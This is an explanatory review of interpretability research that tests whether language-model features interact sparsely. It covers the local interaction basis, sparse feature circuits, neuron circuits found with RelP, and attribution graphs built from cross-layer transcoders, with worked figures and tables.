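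This is very sparse, but the models were simple. They classified 46.6 to 48.4 per cent of test images correctly, while a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets 41 per cent and a basic convolutional network can reach 87. The theory guarantees one edge per feature for purely linear layers, so a network that does only somewhat better than a linear classifier may be an easy case. The network may also need few directions in each layer because there are only ten output classes. If it needs ten, 25 edges would give each direction two or three inputs.

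One of LIB's features in these models separates animals from vehicles. Bushnaq and colleagues found it as a single direction in every layer, with strong edges connecting it from layer to layer, while PCA spread the same information over several directions. When they set this feature to its average value for the image's true group, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. Some gain is unsurprising because the change gives the network part of the answer, but the gain still shows that the network uses this direction to tell the two groups apart.

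### Language models

TinyStories-1M is an eight-layer language model with a million parameters, trained on simple stories. Its residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, has 64 dimensions. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in all of the model's attention and MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues say the share of edges removed rose from roughly 80 to 90 per cent, which would halve the number that remain.

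On GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the edges in both bases while keeping the rise in loss below 0.1. LIB tended to do better than PCA in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. In a post announcing the work, Bushnaq and colleagues said the gain over PCA was slight on TinyStories-1M and absent on GPT-2.

These percentages still leave many edges. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but to treat each layer as a function of the one before, Bushnaq and colleagues pass the residual stream along next to the normalised copy that attention and MLP layers read. The input side may therefore have up to 1,536 dimensions. These widths give the following rough estimates for a single attention or MLP layer:

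| Input and output features | Edges left if 95% are removed | Edges left if 80% are removed |
|---|---|---|
| 768 and 768 | 29,000 (38 per output feature) | 118,000 (154 per output feature) |
| 1,536 and 768 | 59,000 (77 per output feature) | 236,000 (307 per output feature) |

The test also prunes one layer at a time and leaves the rest of the model intact. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers in total, and pruning all of them this heavily at once would probably raise the loss by much more than 0.1.

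These percentages also don't show that the network's edges are unusually sparse. In a matrix of random, normally distributed numbers, the largest 20 per cent of entries account for about 65 per cent of the sum of squares, so one can discard most entries of even a structureless matrix and keep much of its effect. The comparison with PCA shows which basis is sparser, but a comparison with a random network, as in the Jacobian experiments, would better test whether either is sparse.

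The features were no easier to interpret than PCA's. The first four mostly tracked a token's position in the text, and Bushnaq and colleagues could make little sense of most others they looked at. They also found no modules. They conclude that LIB is not useful for large language models in its current form.

### Why did the edges stay dense?

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the fault lies in their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. They explain in the post that they chose it to start with the simplest version of the theory and to make a different bet from the rest of the field. If the model stores features in superposition, no choice of 768 axes can give each feature its own axis. The axes are then mixtures of features, and each axis has the edges of all the features it mixes.

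Bushnaq and colleagues' treatment of layer normalisation shows how an extra variable can make a graph sparser. Layer normalisation divides every activation by a measure of how spread out all the activations are, so each input affects each output, which makes about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues made the variance a separate feature and split the step in two. Each activation then has one edge to the variance, one edge from the variance, and one edge to its own next value in each half, for a total of about 3,000 edges. They did this by hand for one variable they already knew about, but a learned dictionary might find others.

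A reader of the post noticed a tension between the theory of free directions, which suggests that a network uses fewer variables than it has dimensions, and superposition, which suggests that it uses more. The reader said both could be true, the first of the weights and the second of the activations, but the data would have to be rather special.

The Jacobian SAEs partly test this explanation, since they had many more features than dimensions, and their connections were sparser. But that result is for single tokens, whereas LIB has to use the same edges for a whole dataset.

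Some evidence also suggests that large dictionaries aren't needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. A layer cannot have more neurons than dimensions, so a basis without extra features seems able to give sparse circuits too. This doesn't contradict the LIB result, for two reasons. First, the paper studies circuits, which concern particular behaviours. Second, the LIB graph treats each MLP as a single step from one set of residual-stream features to the next, so it doesn't include the 3,072 hidden neurons of a GPT-2 MLP.

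LIB may also have had too little data. For GPT-2, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the principal components from 51 million tokens but the Jacobians from only 512,000, which already took about 24 hours of GPU time. For TinyStories-1M, they used 10 million tokens for the Jacobians, 20 times as many for a model with a twelfth of the width, and LIB consistently beat PCA. More data might therefore have widened the gap on GPT-2. They didn't try this because even an improvement like the one on TinyStories-1M would have left the graph too dense to be useful. That seems reasonable, although the two models differ in both size and amount of data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each matters.

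Singular vectors may also be the wrong thing to look for, because they concentrate the next layer's sensitivity in as few directions as possible rather than giving each output few inputs. M sums squared derivatives over all the next layer's features, so rotating those features among themselves leaves M unchanged, even though it can turn a sparse Jacobian into a dense one. This does no harm in linear layers, where requiring uncorrelated features on both sides is normally enough to align them, but that isn't guaranteed in nonlinear layers.

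LIB can fail on the two units from the first section, which compute 3x + y and x + 3y before a ReLU. Suppose x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that both units are on for half of the inputs and only the first is on for the rest. The singular vectors are then about (0.84, 0.54) and (−0.54, 0.84). When both units are on, the Jacobian in these axes has rows (3.06, −0.80) and (2.47, 1.97), so every edge is present. Using 3x + y and x + 3y as the features would remove the extra edges, but these have a correlation of 0.6. LIB cannot find them because its whitening step makes its features uncorrelated over the dataset. Features that people care about are often correlated too, such as whether a text is about cooking and whether it mentions salt.

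Farnik and colleagues replaced the singular vectors with a penalty on absolute derivatives, which does change when the features rotate. But they also used much larger dictionaries, so we can't tell from their result whether the earlier problem was a poor criterion or too few features. It would help to train a dictionary with the same penalty but only as many features as dimensions, and then count edges with LIB's ablation test.

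Finally, the interactions may really be dense. The limited space that forces features to overlap also forces the weights between them to overlap. An article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread argues that even a perfect set of features would therefore have unwanted connections. LIB's failure is weak evidence for this kind of density, since a poor choice of axes would produce the same result.

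The premise is also a problem for language models. LIB discards a direction only if it has almost no variance or almost no influence over the whole dataset. A language model may have few such directions, because it needs many things only rarely, such as the grammar of a language that makes up a tiny part of its training text. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by several of the same researchers, later turned to weights that are free on only some inputs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since applied a method from this line of work to a language model with 67 million parameters.

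## How many features or neurons does one behaviour need?

The local interaction basis had to describe a language model on all kinds of text with one set of edges. A single behaviour is easier to describe, because researchers can ignore whatever the model does only for other tasks. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues needed only about 100 features and error terms to reproduce most of a small language model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of it. Arora and colleagues have since found circuits of about 200 neurons in a much larger model, without using a dictionary. These studies all counted nodes, and the one experiment that counted edges found denser connections.

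### Finding a circuit

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the embeddings of Pythia-70M and for three sites in each of its six layers: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. For Google's 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, they used SAEs that Google had already published. At each site, they replaced the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction plus the error term, which doesn't change the model's output. The features and error terms became the nodes of a graph. In the agreement experiments, a feature that was active on two tokens counted as two nodes.

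The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric m is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms, for example log P(are) − log P(is). The indirect effect of a node a is the change in m when the node takes the value it has on the other prompt:

IE = m(x_clean, with a set to a_patch) − m(x_clean)

Suppose m is −2 on "The teacher". If setting one feature to its value on "The teachers" raises m to −0.5, that feature's indirect effect is 1.5.

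Measuring this exactly takes one run of the model per node, and the Pythia-70M dictionaries have about 620,000 features for every token. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effect by multiplying the gradient of m with respect to the node by the change a_patch − a_clean. One backward pass gives this estimate for all nodes, but the estimate is too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients, computed with ten points between a_clean and a_patch, largely correct this underestimate. Marks and colleagues then average the effects over all prompts and keep the nodes whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold.

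An edge from node u to a later node d has the weight

(∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

where the middle derivative holds all nodes between the two constant. Because of the first factor, these edges differ from the Jacobian entries in earlier sections. Two features can interact strongly and still have a weak edge if d barely affects the choice of verb. A second threshold, usually about a tenth of the first, determines which edges appear in the circuit.

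To score a circuit C, they fix every node outside it at its mean for that token position and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the average metric of the full model and m(∅) is the average with all nodes at their means. If these are 3 and 0.5, and the circuit alone gives 2.5, its faithfulness is 2/2.5, or 0.8. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit: the researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. If the metric then falls to 0.75, completeness is 0.1. Despite its name, a low score is good, because it means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

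### Verb agreement in two models

The task has four versions. The verb can directly follow its subject ("The parents … are"), or a prepositional phrase can come between them ("The secretaries near the cars … have"). In the other two, the verb belongs to a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers … like") or comes after one ("The athlete that the managers like … does"). Averaged over the four versions, on pairs they had not used to find the circuits, Marks and colleagues got these results:

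| Model | Features and error terms for most of the behaviour | Neurons for half of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The gap in completeness was similar. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the behaviour, whereas doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

Marks and colleagues ignored the first third of each circuit when they computed these scores, because nodes in early layers mostly process specific words, and the held-out sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuits. The results are therefore much more informative about how the models carry grammatical number to the verb than about how they recognise that a noun is plural.

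A circuit with hundreds of nodes is also hard to read. Raising the threshold for including nodes made the circuits for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause easier to interpret, leaving 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both models, some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the end of the relative clause, where the model brings in the subject's number again. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase. The circuits for prepositional phrases share over 85 per cent of their features with these circuits, so the models seem to handle both constructions similarly. But the relative-clause circuits each have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the algorithm people can read from them accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

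### Error terms as nodes

Counting an error term as one node makes feature circuits look smaller than they are. A feature or a neuron is a single number, but an error term is a vector with 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, and repeated the comparison without error terms. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, while removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the models and limited how faithful even large circuits could be. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a similar result for agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2-2B, where ablating the residual-stream error nodes completely destroyed performance.

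The quality of the Pythia SAEs helps explain the difference between sites. Marks and colleagues measured it on general text, replacing the activations at one site at a time with their reconstruction:

| Site | Variance that the features explain | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

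The features leave a similar share of the variance unexplained everywhere, but the unexplained part matters far more in the residual stream, because the residual stream carries everything that later layers read. An error in an MLP output affects only what that MLP adds. The circuit experiment also removes the error terms of many layers at once, so the damage probably accumulates.

The figure of about 100 nodes therefore depends on some large vectors that nobody has interpreted. Better dictionaries might reduce this dependence. *Sparse Feature Circuits* noted in an earlier version that error nodes generally accounted for less of the effect in circuits from better SAEs, but it gave no numbers.

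### Which neurons to count

Arora and colleagues question the choice of neurons in the comparison. The "neurons" that Marks and colleagues used are the coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. But an MLP also has hidden neurons, whose activations it multiplies by its last weight matrix. Arora and colleagues call these values the MLP activations.

The difference between hidden neurons and MLP outputs matters because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, which gives the hidden layer a natural set of axes. An MLP output has no such axes, since one could rotate it and undo the rotation in the weights applied to it. Suppose a single hidden neuron responds to plural nouns. When active, it adds a vector to the output that generally has nonzero entries in all coordinates. The output has 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, so one node in the hidden layer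 can become thousands of nodes at the output.

Arora and colleagues tested this on the same four agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of sentences per task to rank the nodes by integrated gradients, kept the k highest and scored the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. Circuits of MLP outputs needed about 100 times as many nodes as circuits of MLP activations to reach similar scores. The activations also had more extreme attribution scores, so fewer neurons added up to the same total. These scores were distributed fairly evenly over the layers, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs were nearly all in the last two.

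With integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP activations. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with RelP, a method that they and another group developed at the same time. RelP freezes several nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take on the current input: the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and part of the MLP's nonlinearity. A single backward pass through this simplified model then gives

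score of neuron v = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where x′ is the other sentence in the pair.

One nonlinear step remains, the multiplication inside Llama's gated MLPs. If the two values for a neuron are 3 and 2, their product is 6. But multiplying each value by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12. RelP halves the gradient at each such product so that the scores add up to the product itself. Arora and colleagues use the simplified model only for ranking and test the circuits in the original model.

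With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 460,000 MLP neurons at each token. RelP only slightly improved the circuits from SAEs on MLP outputs and did not improve those from SAEs on the residual stream, so the neurons now did as well as the features.

The 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism. Arora and colleagues ablate one kind of site at a time, so the attention layers keep working normally during the MLP ablations. The circuits Marks and colleagues found include nodes from attention layers and the residual stream, so the two totals don't show that Llama needs twice as many nodes as Pythia. It's more useful to compare different nodes within the same experiment.

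The improvement from RelP also shows that these counts are upper bounds, because the circuits shrank when the ranking improved, even though the network stayed the same. Feature circuits might shrink further too. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* optimises a mask to learn which features to keep, and reports circuits clear enough to help researchers design inputs on which the full model fails. RelP is not always the better ranking, however. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark where the nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, and the score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes. RelP scored 0.08, the same as an older gradient method.

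### Other models and prompts

Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the 2B model, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. In both models, they were close in size to circuits made of SAE features. Quadrupling the size of the dictionaries made little difference to the size of the feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues needed 50,000 neurons for the same model, and a hundredth of that is 500, the number of nodes in their feature circuits. This calculation is crude, because the 50,000 came from several kinds of site, but it suggests that most of the original gap could come from the choice of neurons. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on Pythia-70M, which has a simpler kind of MLP.

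Many behaviours have no natural second sentence to compare with, so Arora and colleagues repeated the ranking with zero in place of the neuron's activation on the other sentence. MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than other sites, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. Setting the ablated neurons to zero rather than to their mean led to the same conclusion. But the prompts were still the agreement sentences, and the score still compared the singular and plural verb forms. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking doesn't need paired sentences, but this is only a limited step towards natural text.

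Arora and colleagues' other main task requires more reasoning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model trained for conversation, 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier researchers had used cross-layer transcoders to trace how another model answers this question. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each had an attribution score of at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next tokens. From these, Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital.

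They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single neuron from the group for saying a capital had an effect on most of the 50 questions, and could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

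This is good evidence that individual neurons can have a clear role in an answer, but it doesn't test the circuit's faithfulness, because the rest of the network stayed intact. The 23 neurons were also hand-picked from the 257, and Arora and colleagues say that reasonably comprehensive circuits still have too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

### Counting the edges

A circuit with few nodes can still have many edges, since 200 neurons can have up to 19,900 connections between them. Marks and colleagues draw edges in their circuits, but they vary only the node threshold to produce their faithfulness curves. Ablating a node removes all its edges, but every edge between the remaining nodes stays, even if it isn't drawn. The same applies to the 200 neurons in Llama. These experiments therefore don't test whether each feature or neuron depends on only a few others.

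Arora and colleagues tested edges in a separate experiment. They took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, which gives about 500,000 possible edges per example, and weighted each edge by

(share of the target's activation that comes from the source) × (score of the target)

If a target neuron has a score of 0.2 and an activation of 4, of which 1 comes from the source neuron, the edge between them has a weight of 0.05. Arora and colleagues compared three ways of computing this weight. The best was a version of RelP that measures only direct effects, ignoring paths through other MLPs between the two neurons. They reached over 80 per cent faithfulness by keeping the strongest edges by this measure, about 100,000 in total.

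The paper describes this as 10 per cent of the candidates, but 100,000 out of 500,000 is 20 per cent. The average neuron would have 50 incoming edges at 10 per cent and 100 at 20 per cent. Both are far more than the 5 arguments per function that make sparse interaction attractive. As with the local interaction basis, we would also need a comparison with a random network to know whether a fifth of the edges is unusually few.

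The number is even more surprising given the node result. If 200 neurons are enough for near-perfect faithfulness, then the 19,900 possible edges between them are enough too. Yet the edge experiment used five times as many edges and did worse. The two experiments differ in details such as the use of paired sentences, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. The ranking of edges may be poor, or many weak edges may matter together, so that cutting them does more damage than their individual weights suggest.

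The strictness of the edge test is also uncertain. Arora and colleagues remove a neuron from the circuit when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and they define ablation as setting neurons to their mean. They don't explain how they cut an edge between two neurons that both remain. If such edges stayed active, the circuit had more than 100,000 working edges and the real requirement may be higher. They tested only MLP activations, so there is no matching count for SAE features, which could need far fewer edges than neurons do.

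### A sparse network or an easy task?

The neuron results can be read as evidence that the sparsity belongs to the network. If hidden neurons and dictionaries of several sizes all give small circuits, the dictionary can't be what makes them small. Neurons are in one respect stronger evidence than SAE features, because a neuron circuit has no error terms that could contain part of the computation. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer architectures may favour sparse MLPs, since gated MLPs might store more features without becoming denser.

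The other reading is that agreement tasks are too easy to reveal a difference between good and mediocre units. All prompts in a task have the same structure, and ablated nodes keep their average values for that structure. The circuit therefore only has to carry the one thing that varies, which is whether the subject is singular or plural. It doesn't have to compute that the sentence has a relative clause or that a verb comes next. A few units that track number would be enough, even if they also do many other things.

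Some of the neurons in the Llama circuits seem to have several uses. According to automatically written descriptions, one neuron in a circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase responds to French verb forms such as "pourrait" when its activation is negative, and to chemical production processes when it is positive. Agreement prompts about secretaries and cars don't mention chemistry, so the second use adds no edges to the circuit in this test. On general text, the neuron would need edges for both uses.

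Results on these tasks differ by a factor of 100 between MLP activations and MLP outputs, so the tasks are sensitive enough to rule out a bad basis. But they may not be sensitive enough to distinguish a neuron with several uses from a feature with one.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could rely on either gender or profession. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and ablated those. On biographies balanced for gender, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, and its agreement with the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance.

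Ablating 55 neurons instead gave accuracies of 75.5 per cent for profession and 73.2 per cent for gender, even though the researchers used balanced, labelled data to choose the neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating neurons in the same way made the classifier slightly worse. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in gender are also useful for profession. These results support the view that features are better separated than neurons, but the neurons were again coordinates of outputs and the residual stream. Repeating the experiment with MLP activations would test the neuron basis more rigorously than the verb agreement task does.

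Marks and colleagues also worked without templates. They sorted ordinary text into thousands of clusters, each meant to represent one behaviour of Pythia-70M, and computed a circuit for each. They used only tokens that the model predicted correctly and with confidence, and they leave evaluating these circuits as an open problem. In the examples they describe, even a narrow cluster combined several mechanisms. To continue a numbered list, the model uses both general features for the next item in a sequence and features that recognise one specific number in a repeated pattern. The number of nodes that "one behaviour" needs therefore depends partly on how finely one divides the model's behaviour.

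Adding tasks one at a time and counting the edges per node after each addition could distinguish between the two readings. If each unit has a single use, the number of edges per node should level off. If neurons look sparse only because each task involves just one of their uses, the number should keep rising for neurons and rise more slowly for features.

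## What do attribution graphs explain, and what do they leave out?

An attribution graph traces which features contributed to one output token on one prompt, and through which other features. Unlike the circuits in the previous section, it doesn't require sentence templates or a score chosen in advance, so researchers can study sparsity on almost any text, one input at a time. The usual way to build these graphs also gives each pair of features a weight that doesn't depend on the input, which provides some evidence about connections over all inputs.

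### Edges with a fixed part

How one SAE feature affects another through an MLP depends on the input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show that this feature activates a later one. But English surnames might activate the later feature too, and on other prompts Polish surnames might not activate it at all. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but doesn't show what mattered on each prompt.

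Transcoders separate the two kinds of information. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the MLP's input activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Features in later layers read from the same stream. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is therefore

(activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

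Only the first factor depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5, feature i contributes 1 to feature j when feature i's activation is 2, and nothing when it is inactive. The nonlinearity is now inside the nodes, since each feature applies a ReLU to the sum of its inputs. So these edges run from one MLP to a later one, unlike those in the Jacobian experiments, which ran from an MLP's input to its output.

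Influence can also travel between tokens through an attention head. In that case, Dunefsky and colleagues multiply the influence by the attention score, which measures how much one token draws on another, and take the score as given. To find a circuit, they start from one feature, keep its largest contributors, and repeat this for each of them.

The fixed weights can reveal what a feature does before anyone looks at example texts. The five tokens with the strongest direct effect on one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. Transcoder features seem about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

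### A replacement for the whole model

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, extended this approach to whole models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer but help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

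ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

where a_ℓ′ lists the feature activations at layer ℓ′. Training minimises the squared error over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

| Model | Features in the largest transcoder | Active per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024 | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

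Replacing all the MLPs with these reconstructions gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so this figure is not an average over ordinary text.

A replacement model whose predictions differ from the original's half the time is an unreliable basis for explaining the original. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add the error term at every layer and token as a constant, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, as RelP does. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly, but it would match even with a bad transcoder, because the error terms make up any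 difference.

Freezing also makes all interactions between features linear. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a weight, and that weight is summed over every path between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's incoming edges sum to its value before the threshold that decides whether it activates. The graph also has nodes for the prompt tokens, the candidate output tokens and the error terms. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

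In one of the paper's examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the right letter in the right position, and these activate features for saying "DAG". The researchers group three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts into one "supernode" because they have the same role here. When the researchers reversed the sign of a word's features, the features for its initial became less active, as expected from the graph.

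### From millions of edges to a readable graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph:

1. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum over all edges into the same node. Each node's incoming edges then add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
2. They add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. For example, if a feature supplies half the input of a second feature, which supplies 40 per cent of the input of the output token, this path has strength 0.2.
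3. They rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the highest until these account for 80 per cent of it.
4. Among the remaining nodes, they score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the edges that make up 98 per cent of the total.

Pruning typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and leaves one edge in 500, while the share of the behaviour the graph explains falls by about 20 per cent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. With 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, for instance, the average node has 67 inputs.

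Ameisen and colleagues published graphs at four node thresholds for another invented acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should continue with "SG". They measure completeness as the share of the nodes' input that comes from other nodes in the graph, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Input from error terms or pruned nodes counts as missing.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
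|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

With about 88 active features per token and roughly ten tokens, the full graph would have had around 900 features, plus error nodes. Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, or 0.0004 per node removed, while pruning from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, or 0.004 per node removed. So a few nodes matter much more than the rest, but the many weak ones together still account for a noticeable share of completeness.

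This is better evidence that few nodes matter than that each node has few inputs. Cutting the number of nodes by a factor of 10 cuts the number of possible pairs by a factor of about 100, which accounts for most of the 500-fold drop in edges. If the surviving nodes were as densely connected as the others, about one in five of the edges between them remains. These remaining edges carry 98 per cent of the edge score. With normally distributed random numbers, one would have to keep about 84 per cent of them to retain 98 per cent of their total absolute value, so the edge scores are far more unequal than such numbers. But each edge's score is multiplied by the influence of its target node, so some of the inequality comes from a few important nodes rather than a few strong connections.

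The cross-layer design also shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders with one dictionary per layer give a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them all with features in layer 1. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the original model may amplify the signal layer by layer, in which case the simpler graph misdescribes it. Some of the sparsity in these graphs may therefore come from the replacement model rather than the original.

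### How much of the answer does a graph account for?

Completeness gives partial credit to a node if most of its input comes from features, even when those features depend heavily on error terms further back. The replacement score is stricter. It measures the share of influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report:

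| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even with the better transcoder, 39 per cent of the influence on this answer starts somewhere the graph does not explain.

The two replacement scores may differ mostly because the paths differ in length. In a different example, the average path from a token to the output has 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. If 80 per cent of the input is accounted for at each step, about 60 per cent is still accounted for after 2.3 steps. At 78 per cent per step, about 40 per cent is still accounted for after 3.7 steps. Both results are close to the measured scores. If so, the two graphs explain individual nodes about equally well, but errors accumulate over fewer steps with the cross-layer transcoder.

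Error nodes can dominate an attribution graph when the text is unusual. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show what activated the features behind the model's refusal.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Haiku. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For the published graphs, they also marked important nodes so that pruning would keep them, and merged each token's error nodes across all layers into one. The size of these graphs therefore doesn't measure how sparse the model is.

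The best-known example is the Dallas question from the previous section. In Haiku's graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues found Texas neurons in Llama, which makes it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of the dictionary.

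Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. Part of this agreement is almost automatic, because while the attention patterns stay frozen, a feature's direct effect on another depends on the same linear weights that the researchers used to draw the edge. The test is more informative about indirect effects, which pass through other features.

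They also made the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A single edge in an attribution graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

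### Weights over all inputs

For two transcoder features, the fixed part of the edge is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. Virtual weights are dense. Millions of features share the residual stream, so practically every pair has some weight, even if the two features are never active together. These unwanted connections are another form of the interference that superposition causes. Sparse virtual weights would have been strong evidence for sparsity over all inputs, at least in the replacement model.

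Large virtual weights are not reliably meaningful. Ameisen and colleagues examined all the virtual weights of 1,000 features from their graphs of addition problems, using about 150 million tokens to see which features were ever active together. Most weights were tiny and connected features that were never active on the same token. A significant proportion of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile also connected such features. Some of these pairs may be active together in rare text that the sample missed.

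To filter out interference, they multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. For source i and target j, with activations a_i and a_j, the corrected weight is

V_ij × (average of a_i a_j) / (average of a_j)

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation on each token. Suppose a target always has activation 4 when it is active, and the source has activation 3 on half of those tokens and 0 on the rest. The fraction is then 1.5, and a virtual weight of 0.2 becomes 0.3. If the source is never active when the target is, even a virtual weight of 5 becomes zero.

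For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights came from features with no obvious relation to games. After the correction, far more of the top connections made sense, and those that already had, such as the one from a feature for ultimate frisbee, were still there.

The correction removes spurious connections, but it also ranks some extremely small virtual weights among the strongest because the two features are often active together. The new ranking therefore reflects correlations in the text as well as the network's weights. It also misses suppression. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero even though the connection is what keeps the second feature off. The Jacobian method misses these connections too.

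The correction also makes it harder to tell whether interactions are sparse. It sets the weight to zero for every pair of features that are never active together, so the table can be very sparse just because activations are. Testing for sparse interaction would require counting how many connections each feature needs among the features that are active with it.

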